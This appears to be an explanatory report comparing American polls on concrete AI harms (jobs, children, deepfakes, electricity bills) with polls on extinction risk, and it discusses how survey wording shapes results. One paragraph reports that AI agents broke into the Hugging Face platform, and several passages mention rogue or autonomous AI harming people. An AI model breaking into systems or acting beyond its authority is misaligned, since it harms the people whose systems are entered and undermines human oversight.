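# Public worry about concrete AI harms compared with extinction risk

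## What concern, salience and willingness to act each measure

People can worry about artificial intelligence (AI) without treating it as a priority or acting on it, and pollsters measure worry, priority and action with different questions. Large majorities say they worry about AI, but few people name it as a priority, and fewer still have gone to a meeting, given money or marched over it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilize people around AI risks, cites polls in which around 60% are concerned about losing control of AI, and a five-country survey in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

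Five harms recur in these polls. Jobs are lost when employers use AI for work they used to pay people to do, then hire fewer people or lay some off. The fear about children is mostly that chatbots may draw them into damaging attachments or encourage self-harm. Deepfakes are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people that can be used for fraud, sexual humiliation or political deception. Electricity prices may rise because the data centers that run AI use a lot of power, and utilities may spread the cost of new plants and lines across all customers' bills. On the usual account, extinction could follow if companies built AI systems more capable than people and lost control of them, and the systems pursued aims incompatible with human survival.

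Concrete harms are ones people can already see or expect in daily life, such as job loss, harm to children, deepfakes and higher electricity prices. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI wipes out humanity.

### Six measures

The questions below are typical of their kind, though pollsters vary the wording.

| Measure | What it is | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated concern | How worried people say they are when a pollster names a harm | "How concerned are you that AI will take people's jobs?" |
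| Perceived likelihood | How probable people think the harm is | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years?" |
| Perceived severity | How bad people think the harm would be if it came | "If AI raised electricity prices where you live, how serious would that be for your household?" |
| Support for a policy | Whether people favor a particular rule | "Do you favor or oppose a ban on AI companions for children?" |
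| Issue salience | How much the issue weighs with people against all other issues | "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" |
| Willingness to act | What people say they would do about the issue | "Would you attend a public meeting about AI in your area?" |

Stated concern reflects both how likely people think a harm is and how severe they think it would be. When asked about extinction, one person may answer "very concerned" because she expects it, and another because he thinks even a 1% chance is intolerable. A poll that measures only concern records the same answer for both. Concern about electricity prices reflects likelihood more than severity, since a rise is easy to believe in and bearable for most households.

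Respondents can express support for a policy with less thought or commitment than the other measures require. They can favor a law without having thought about it before the interview, and without minding much if the legislature drops it.

Another weakness of rating scales is that people can rate everything highly. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, observed that a scale from "very important" to "not important at all" gives almost no basis for telling issues apart. One remedy is a forced choice, in which people must pick one or a few items from a list.

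### A town of 100 people

In a hypothetical poll of 100 adults, 70 say that AI concerns them. The pollster then asks everyone to name the single most important problem facing the country. Of the 70, 30 name the cost of living, 15 health care, 12 immigration, 8 crime and 5 AI. The other 65 are still just as worried about AI, but they could name only one problem.

A month later, one of the 5 attends an evening meeting about AI. Of the other 4, one never hears about it, one works nights, one thinks meetings change nothing, and one assumes that enough other people will go.

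These counts can also rank two harms in opposite orders. Suppose 80 people in the town worry about deepfakes and 2 put them first, while 50 worry about job loss and 10 put it first. An organizer who looks only at concern will pick deepfakes and start with 2 committed people instead of 10.

Climate change, which has a much longer polling record than AI, shows how far these measures can differ. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2024), 62% of registered voters preferred a candidate who supports action on global warming, 39% called a candidate's position on it "very important" to their presidential vote, and 3% chose it as their most important voting issue. Global warming ranked 19th of 28 issues by the share of voters calling it "very important", but 12th by the share choosing it above all others. This can happen when most people care only moderately about an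 issue and a few care a great deal.

### Issue publics, and why politicians notice them

Political scientists call the minority who care intensely about one issue an issue public. *Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) described the American public as many small groups of this kind, with most people belonging to very few. Self-interest, social identity or a cherished value determines which groups a person belongs to. Members think about the issue often, see rival candidates as far apart on it, and rarely change their minds.

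Researchers usually identify an issue public, the people who care intensely about an issue, by asking respondents how important the issue is to them personally and counting those who choose the top answer. Krosnick and MacInnis (2024), in *American Understanding of Climate Change*, did this for global warming in a survey of 1,000 American adults. While 76% thought warming would be a very or somewhat serious problem for the United States if nobody acted, 21% belonged to the issue public. That group had more than doubled from 9% in 1997, while the share of Americans expecting the planet to warm over the next century had barely changed, from 74% to 75%.

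Wlezien argues that voters watch what politicians do on issues that matter to them, so politicians have a selfish reason to heed public opinion on those issues. When an issue has low salience, politicians can disappoint a large majority with few consequences for themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI and expect that, without public pressure, policy will follow the technology lobby and the preferences of the administration in office.

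But the link between caring about an issue and voting on it is weaker than this account suggests. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined American election surveys that had begun to ask respondents how important each issue was to them, and found that the answers added little or nothing to explanations of the vote. *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (Krosnick, 1988) acknowledged that the existing evidence was thin and tested the link again with better methods. The effect appeared in 8 of 13 tests, but in only 2 of those once the analysis included voters' party and ideology.

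*More Important, but for What Exactly* (Leeper and Robison, 2020) reports the largest test so far of whether people who call an issue important give more weight to candidates' positions on it. They clearly did for 8 of the 48 measures of issue importance taken from American election surveys between 1980 and 2008, when chance alone would have produced 2 or 3. In a follow-up experiment, 743 people chose between pairs of invented presidential candidates with randomly assigned positions, and again importance made no consistent difference. Leeper and Robison acknowledge that their fixed lists of issues may have missed the ones respondents cared about.

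So membership of an issue public is a poor predictor of someone's vote, but there is better evidence that it predicts other behavior. Leeper and Robison themselves cite a large body of research in which people who find an issue important learn more about it and do more to express their view. Krosnick and MacInnis add donations to lobbying groups to the list. Membership is therefore more useful to an organizer looking for volunteers and donors than to a campaign manager trying to predict votes.

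### The most-important-problem question

Most claims about salience rest on the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's biggest problem without giving them a list. Wlezien objects that the question mixes up how much an issue matters to someone with how badly it is currently going.

His model makes the mixture explicit. Each person *i* gives each issue *j* a weight *b*, and the weights add up to 1. An issue is a problem to the extent that what the person wants, *S*, differs from what the person is getting, *Q*. The answer to the survey question is the issue with the largest product of the two:

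most important problem = the issue *j* with the highest *b*<sub>ij</sub> × |*S*<sub>ij</sub> − *Q*<sub>j</sub>|

An invented voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, AI 0.3 and health care 0.2. Prices are high, so the economy scores 0.4 as a problem, while AI scores 0.5 and health care 0.3. Multiplying each weight by its problem score gives 0.20, 0.15 and 0.06, so she answers "the economy". A year later prices have settled and the economy scores 0.2 as a problem. Its product falls to 0.10, below AI's 0.15, so she answers "AI", although neither AI nor her view of it has changed.

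Wlezien looked for this effect in Gallup's polls from 1973 to 2000. He used an index of leading economic indicators to measure how bad the economy was, and Americans' dislike of Russia to measure the threat from abroad. Together, these two measures accounted for about 73% of the variation in how often people named economic problems, just under 60% for foreign affairs, and 68% for all other problems. Mentions of that last group, which would have included AI, rose and fell largely with conditions unrelated to the issues in it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the series has only 28 yearly points and the Russia question stopped in 1994.

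Rewording the "most important problem" question does not remove its ambiguity. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared it with a version asking for the most important "issue" and found very similar answers. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) found another ambiguity: some people name the issue that matters most to them, while others name the one they think tops the national agenda. A burst of news about AI could therefore lead more people to name it, even if they don't care much about it.

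The question is still useful for seeing which other issues AI competes with at a given moment. It is a poor measure of whether people care more about AI from one year to the next, unless one also looks at what happened to those other issues.

### Saying and doing

Willingness to act measures what people predict they will do, and they tend to overestimate it. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* describes a Dutch study of a petition against cruise missiles in the 1980s. Of the people who said they intended to sign, 18.2% had changed their minds some months later. Of the rest, 14.8% never signed. About 70% of those who had said they would sign therefore did so, even though signing takes only a minute.

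Far more sympathizers fail to take part when the act is more demanding. In a related study from the same campaign, 74% of those sampled opposed the missiles and 4% went to a large demonstration against them. Sympathizers needed to be in touch with the movement, know others who were going, think the demonstration would have some effect, and be free that day. They also had to be asked. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) note in *Open and Closed Mobilization Patterns* that nobody took part if the organizers had failed to reach them.

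Indifference explains little of the drop from concern to action. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, 13% of residents who shared the aims of the local protest organization took part in its activities. Among the rest, 26% had not known the organization existed and only 4% denied the problem was serious. People who agree with a campaign may also leave the work to others, which is known as the free-rider problem. A law against deepfakes, for example, would protect everyone, including those who did nothing to win it.

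A turnout of 1 in 100 is therefore not evidence that the other 69 worried people were insincere. According to *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015), even mass mobilization usually involves no more than a few percent of a population. Across 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6–7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration on any subject in the previous year, and 25–26% had signed a petition.

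### Reading a poll

The first thing to check is whom the pollster interviewed and how those people were chosen. Krosnick and MacInnis used a random sample of adults. Leeper and Robison drew theirs from a commercial online panel, and it was whiter and better educated than the national population. The George Mason figures cover registered voters rather than all adults.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue for campaigning on concrete harms, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, whose own survey supplies much of their evidence. This doesn't invalidate the numbers, but it is a reason to read the full questionnaire.

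The response options are part of a question's wording and can affect the results. When the 2008 American National Election Studies survey changed the options on some of its importance questions, significantly more people said the issues were of low importance. Headlines also tend to combine response categories. The 76% who see warming as a serious problem include everyone who said "somewhat", and the question was how serious it would be if nothing were done about it.

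Question order matters because earlier questions influence what people think of when they answer later ones. More people will name AI as the country's biggest problem if they are asked after questions about twenty AI harms than if they are asked first. Leeper and Robison asked people about issues a week before asking them to choose candidates, because they feared that respondents would otherwise make the two sets of answers match.

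Last is the margin of error, the range within which chance alone could have moved a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave some answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a result of 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 people, and about 6 with a subgroup of 250. Minor issues typically get about 3% on the most-important-problem question. At that level, the margin with 1,000 people is about 1 point, which is a third of the result. An apparent doubling from 1% to 2% may be little more than noise. Weighting a sample to match the population usually widens these margins, and the margin-of-error formula is at best a rough guide for volunteers from an online panel. A change between two polls is subject to the sampling error of both. Krosnick and MacInnis recorded a fall in the global warming issue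 public from 26% in 2020 to 21% in 2024, but did not count it as statistically significant.

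## Polls that rate each AI harm separately

Most published figures on public worry about AI come from questions about a single harm. Pollsters don't use the same question for every harm. They mostly ask what effect people expect AI to have on jobs, and whether its effect on children and household bills will be good or bad. For extinction, they often ask how concerned people are. So when 71% expect fewer jobs in one poll and 73% are concerned about human survival in another, readers can't tell from those numbers which harm worries people more.

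### Jobs

In three American polls from 2026, at least 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28 for its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States "over the next 20 years". 71% chose fewer, up from 64% in August 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

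In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23. Its question was about "job opportunities" instead of jobs and set no time limit. Seventy percent expected a decrease, up from 56% in April 2025. The share expecting more opportunities and the share expecting little difference each fell by 6 points.

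Gallup's figure may be higher than Pew's partly because Pew let people say "not sure", which 14% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 83% expected fewer jobs.

All three polls measure perceived likelihood. A retired engineer may expect fewer jobs without worrying about it, and "fewer" covers anything from a slight dip to mass unemployment. The figures are lower when pollsters ask whether the effect will be good or bad. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,320 adults conducted between June 16 and July 19. Asked what impact AI would have on "employment and jobs" over the next 10 years, 58% expected a negative impact, 12% expected a positive one, and 23% thought the two would balance. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports a similar split from an April Fox News poll,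 in which 56% of voters thought AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helps.

The polls disagree about which age group is most pessimistic about jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z (born 1997–2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest group. Gallup found the reverse among people of working age, with 75% of those under 30 expecting fewer jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. Pew found almost no difference between people under 30 and those aged 30 to 64. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults in May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Quinnipiac's phrase "job opportunities" may make young people think of their own search for work, though no one has tested this. The trend among adults under 30 is clearer, as the share who expect fewer jobs rose by 13 points in one year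 in Gallup's polls and by 12 points in two years in Pew's.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac asked workers, "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete?" Only 10% were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned, while 48% were not concerned at all. The combined 30% is up from 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The latest figure comes from 800 workers and has a margin of error of 4.3 points.

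Workers who expect fewer jobs but feel safe in their own may be right about both. If AI removed one job in ten, every worker could correctly predict a fall in employment, and nine in ten could correctly expect to keep their jobs. Some workers are probably also being optimistic, since 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers in Quinnipiac's poll expected job opportunities to shrink.

In Annenberg's February and March poll, about 41% of working adults worried that they could "lose [their] job or see [their] hours reduced" because of AI, 11 points more than at Quinnipiac. Annenberg's figure for all adults, 29%, is closer to Quinnipiac's, but it includes the 30% who weren't working. A cut in hours is milder and more likely than a job becoming obsolete, which may account for the 11-point difference.

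Concern is higher again when the question covers other people. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research found 79% worried about young people's job prospects and 56% worried about their own family's prospects within a year. The 56% is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30%, because a family can include several workers and a child about to look for a first job. It is also the more striking figure for an organizer, because it concerns people the respondent knows and a date close enough to plan for.

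### Children

Annenberg's summer survey also asked about "children's safety online", and 61% expected AI's impact to be negative while 11% expected it to be positive. More people chose "very negative" for children's safety (40%) than for employment (32%). Annenberg didn't ask this question in its spring wave, so we can't tell whether opinion changed between the two. The wording was also broad, so respondents could have been thinking of a chatbot that encourages self-harm, a stranger with a fake profile or a classmate with an app that makes nude images.

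A higher figure comes from a survey about technology in general. The online polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, and 79% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effects on children's development. Smartphones and social media, which count as technology, may well account for most of this concern. In the same survey, 53% thought social media had been bad for society, and 43% thought AI had.

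In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens on April 1–5, 92% said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 90% said the same about "undressed" images of children, such as in underwear. Each person saw a random selection of 10 items, so fewer than 1,082 people answered each question. Both questions were about what AI companies should permit, so the 92% doesn't show stronger worry than the 61%.

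### Deepfakes

The closest figures on deepfakes are about false information, a broader category. In Annenberg's summer survey, 51% expected AI to have a negative impact on "the accuracy of news and information online" and 12% expected a positive one. YouGov's technology survey found 84% concerned about misinformation, more than about any other effect it reported. The two results are hard to compare because YouGov asked about all technology, and a person can worry about misinformation without believing that AI will make it worse.

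Neither question covers deepfakes that harm private individuals, such as a cloned voice used to trick a grandmother out of her savings or a fake nude of a schoolgirl. These harms have little to do with the accuracy of the news.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, though only 18% were very confident. Yet 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. The true share must be higher, since people who never found out can't report it. As with jobs, some people may see deepfakes as a danger mainly to others.

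### Electricity prices

Annenberg asked 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 about AI's impact on "household utility costs", which include more than electricity. 38% expected a negative impact, the lowest figure for any of the four concrete harms, and 14% expected a positive one.

But 26% weren't sure how AI would affect their bills, compared with 7% on jobs. Excluding them, the negative share rises to 51%. Many people seem not to have formed a view, which is different from expecting a small effect. The unsure share was 40% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 35% among those aged 65 and over.

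Views of the data centers themselves are firmer and are changing fast. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. The answers of the 1,241 people interviewed both times moved by about the same amount, so a change of sample can't explain the rise. Annenberg did not repeat the question on utility costs, so it is unknown whether fear of higher bills also grew.

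In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. Of those opponents, 72% (about 47% of all adults) said electricity costs were part of the reason, 64% said water use was, and 41% said noise was. However, Quinnipiac read out these three reasons, and it is easy to agree with a reason that an interviewer supplies.

Some people bring up utility bills without being asked about them. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* describes dozens of open-ended answers about water, energy, data centers and the power grid, disproportionately from younger women. One wrote: "Use too much water. Raise residential utility bills. Take jobs from humans."

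Polls on AI and the environment are a poor substitute for polls on prices, because a person can worry about emissions but not about a few extra dollars on the monthly bill, or the reverse. In 2025 the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) asked about AI's environmental impact in a survey with AP-NORC, the polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 72% were at least somewhat concerned and 41% were at least very concerned.

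### Extinction

Poll figures on extinction from AI range from 27% to 73%, depending mostly on what the pollster asked. The highest comes from the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found 38% of Americans very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The lowest comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction in a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3.

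Public First conducted a poll for Politico online among 2,064 adults on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

The statement that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" is very easy to accept, because a threat may never materialize and people may survive one that does. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can agree with it and be concerned about the threat. In its technology survey, YouGov asked about a much narrower event, that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 14% were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned (41% in total, after rounding), while 45% were not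 concerned.

Anyone who worries that AI will end humanity has reason to worry that it could threaten humanity, but the reverse doesn't follow, so Quinnipiac's wording should produce the higher figure when the same people answer both questions. YouGov's reference to "a technology" should have narrowed the gap, because it also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Wording can't fully explain a 32-point difference, though. YouGov used an online panel and finished its interviews about seven months before Quinnipiac published.

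Other pollsters have changed the event or attached a condition. Half of Americans told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, that advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Respondents didn't have to say how likely companies were to do that, and significant harm can fall far short of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean injuring just one person. In Britain, YouGov asked in September whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could reasonably give either answer.

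The word "concerned" is a second problem because people can be very concerned about extinction and still think it unlikely. If Quinnipiac's 73% and Jain's 27% described the same population, at least 46% of people would be concerned about AI and human survival without thinking extinction likely. They might be weighing a small chance of an enormous loss, as people do when they buy fire insurance.

Respondents might also be expressing a general dislike of AI. When Quinnipiac asked in March how concerned people were about AI, without naming a harm, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned about human survival in September was also 38%. The match could be chance, but it is what one would expect if many people answer any question about AI based on their overall feeling about it. A pollster could check by asking the same respondents separately how likely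 extinction is, how concerned they are about it and how they feel about AI in general.

News coverage has blurred these distinctions further. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico as saying that 63% of respondents in its poll saw "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity, which is a fair paraphrase of "at least a moderate risk". Landymore (2026) reported the same 63% under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but respondents had estimated a risk, and the reported figures don't measure how afraid they were.

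The September polls also followed an unusual run of news. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown shortly before the Politico poll. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The news may have pushed the survival figures up, but Americans' overall opinion of AI changed little, at least in Quinnipiac's polls, where 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March and 53% did in September.

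### Party and age

Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally worried that AI would end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the latest poll, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. This 17-point gap comes almost entirely from increased concern among liberals.

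The partisan gap is smaller when people judge likelihood. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. The gap is larger on broader questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18–21, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious".

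These gaps are only roughly comparable, because ideology, party and past vote divide the country differently. But they fit the idea that liberals' growing concern about extinction is partly a growing dislike of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI as a whole. Trump's dismissal of the danger may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, but it can't explain why liberals did.

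Among the concrete harms, children's safety divides Democrats and Republicans least. Annenberg found a 9-point gap between Democrats (66%) and Republicans (57%) in the share expecting a negative impact. The gap was 12 points on the accuracy of news, 14 on utility costs, 16 on jobs and 21 on the environment. The 9-point gap is only just outside the margin of error for samples of this size.

Democrats and Republicans who disagree about what AI will do can still agree on what the government should protect. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, but differed more on limiting environmental harm. A campaign about electricity would probably reach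 more Republicans if it focused on bills rather than the climate.

Age matters more than party for some harms. Among adults under 30, 53% expected AI to have a negative effect on utility costs, compared with 25% of those 65 and over, though a third of the older group had no opinion. The younger group was also more likely to expect a negative effect on the accuracy of news (63% to 43%) and on jobs (69% to 50%). Children's safety again showed the smallest gap, 66% to 57%. Annenberg interviewed only a little over 200 people under 30 in each wave, so the figures for that group have a margin of error of about 9 points.

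Young adults' views have also changed more than those of any other age group. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47%. These shifts don't show in the national figure, which was 52% in 2023 and stayed between 50% and 52% from 2024 to 2026.

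### The figures side by side

The table lists the four concrete harms alongside three measures of extinction risk. The party figures for the Politico poll are for Harris and Trump voters.

| Harm | Answer counted | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's safety online | AI's impact will be negative | 61% | 66% | 57% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
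| Jobs | AI's impact will be negative | 58% | 66% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Accuracy of online news (nearest to deepfakes) | AI's impact will be negative | 51% | 57% | 45% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Household utility costs | AI's impact will be negative | 38% | 45% | 31% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
| Extinction | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | – | – | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
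| Extinction | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 |
| Extinction | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% (registered voters) | – | – | Jain, May–June 2026 |

Only the Annenberg figures share a format, though the one for utility costs comes from an earlier wave, and Annenberg did not ask about extinction. People can cite Quinnipiac to argue that the public fears extinction more than any concrete harm, or Jain to argue that it fears extinction least.

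Respondents would rate everything highly even if the questions were better worded. In a March poll by Fox News (2026), 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation, 69% about gun violence and 63% about antisemitism. At least 62% were that concerned about each of the 13 issues Fox reported.

Separate totals for each harm also don't show how many people hold several worries at once. If 61% expect AI to harm children and 58% expect it to harm employment, anywhere from 19% to 58% could expect both. If the overlap is 19%, a campaign on both issues could draw on almost all adults. If it is 58%, adding jobs to a campaign about children would bring in nobody new.

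## Polls that make people choose among AI harms

When people rate harms one at a time, they can call every one worrying. For YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted between March 31 and April 2, 1,099 American adult citizens each rated their concern about 10 possible results of AI, picked at random from a list of 15. Majorities were at least somewhat concerned about each of the 15, from 65% for the reinforcement of social biases to 81% for deepfakes and for the erosion of privacy.

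Counting only people who are "very concerned" widens the spread between the harms, which then range from 37% to 63%, and changes their order. The replacement of human jobs ranks 11th of the 15 on that count, with 45%, but 8th, with 76%, when the "somewhat concerned" are included.

In a forced-choice poll, someone who is very concerned about both deepfakes and job loss has to rank one above the other. Her answer doesn't show how much she cares about either, because someone who hardly thinks about them can give the same answer. Answers also depend on which other harms are on the list.

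Suppose 100 people must choose their main worry about AI from a list, and 40 choose job loss, 35 deepfakes and 25 electricity prices. If a second pollster splits deepfakes into fake political videos (20 votes) and scams with cloned voices (15 votes), electricity prices move into second place, ahead of both, although nobody has changed their mind. Any harm that the pollster leaves off the list gets no votes.

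### Job loss at the top, rogue AI at the bottom

The largest survey comparing AI harms let respondents select more than one. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic classed anyone at the second point or higher as worried. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (relying on AI until one can't think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

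Having to flag harms seems to have made people choosier all the same. Most respondents were not worried about 17 of the 20 harms.

In its text, Anthropic says only that people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* gives the figure from Anthropic's chart, where a rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27%. Destroying civilization is close to extinction but not quite the same.

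In Anthropic's survey, job loss ranked first in every state and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). But in YouGov's spring survey, which drew on the same online panel, the share of people very concerned about jobs was 18 points lower than the share very concerned about deepfakes. The word "personally" in Anthropic's survey may have led more people to choose job loss, because losing a paycheck is more personal than political propaganda.

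In a separate question that spring, YouGov found that 18% of respondents were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The total of 45% is 20 points below the share concerned about the least worrying of the 15 listed harms.

### What people do with AI, and what AI does by itself

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI. According to Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI?*, 403 Americans read about the concerns in random order and rated each from 0 to 4. Misinformation (including deepfakes) ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job loss fourth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and might escape their control, ranked 13th, and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked last.

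Most of these ranks are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The top three scored clearly higher than almost everything below them, but the scores from 4th to 15th place were close together. The study is therefore good evidence that people worry more about misinformation than about superintelligence, but weak evidence that they worry more about job loss than about superintelligence.

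The top three are all things that people do with AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% of respondents and AI agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

Both options were about harm to humanity, so the 52% who chose human misuse were not necessarily choosing concrete harms over extinction risk. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus, for example, would choose human misuse and might have extinction in mind.

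Loss of control also ranks higher when pollsters describe it as gradual. "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" came second in YouGov's list of 15, with 57% very concerned. In Clearer Thinking's study, handing more and more control to AI came seventh, six places above superintelligence, though that gap may be due to chance. People may find it easier to imagine an office letting software make its decisions than a machine seizing power.

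### A poll about data centers

Respondents to one poll seemed more concerned about electricity problems than job loss. Draeger (2026) wrote in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, for RealClearPolling, that 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss "as AI improves".

*What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that Politico's poll asked about the main drawback of building data centers in the United States, not about AI in general. Public First conducted the poll online with 2,093 adults on January 16–19. Electricity is an obvious answer, because a data center draws power whatever its computers are doing. Job loss is less obvious, because it comes from how employers use AI and not from the building, and extinction would be a very strange answer.

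Jobs are also a common reason to support a data center, so someone who expects AI to take their job might still welcome the construction work nearby. Supporters in Politico's poll gave job creation as one of their top reasons. America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found that 39% of Americans ranked good local jobs among the three most convincing reasons to support a data center. It also found that 38% ranked higher utility costs among their top three concerns, and 27% included strain on local water supplies.

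Another January survey, by Blue Rose Research, covered a wider range of effects and found people much more pessimistic about jobs than about electricity. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) reports the results as net scores, in which a negative number means that more people expect harm than benefit. The number of jobs in the country scored −49, and people's own electric bill scored −20. Data privacy, which wasn't among the leading answers in Politico's poll, scored −50.

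The ranking of harms also varied by age in Politico's poll. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, 30% cited job losses, a larger share than cited electricity prices or blackouts.

Draeger's phrase "biggest concern" may also be wrong, because respondents could probably pick more than one drawback. A Politico article reposted by Viral Trends Report (2026) adds that 23% cited the cost to taxpayers. The figures for taxpayer costs, electricity costs, blackouts and job losses add up to 97%, before counting noise, environmental damage or people with no opinion. The list also had two entries about electricity. If Public First had combined them, the single entry could have drawn between 29% and 53%, depending on how many people chose both.

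### What people would pay

Politico's poll also asked people to weigh a data center against higher energy bills. At first, 37% supported a new data center within three miles of their home and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50.

Plautz and Marshall report results for the amounts in between. Support halved at $10. At $25, 39% of likely supporters still backed the project, while 48% of the people who had been open to it turned against it. The $25 figures are shares of a smaller group, but the 12% at $50 is probably a share of all adults. If the likely supporters were the original 37%, then 39% of them would be about 14% of all adults. That falls between roughly 18% at $10 and 12% at $50, as expected if the 12% describes everyone.

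More than half of the total drop came with the first $5. People may have objected to paying anything toward a tech company's data center as much as to the size of the bill. The answers don't show whether people mind higher bills more than lost jobs, because people didn't have to choose between the two.

A Harvard study reached a different conclusion about electricity by inferring people's reasons from their other answers instead of asking for them. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory or a warehouse nearby. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that about two-thirds expected a data center to raise electricity prices. But the expected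 effect on quality of life counted twice as much as the expected effect on electricity prices in explaining who supported one.

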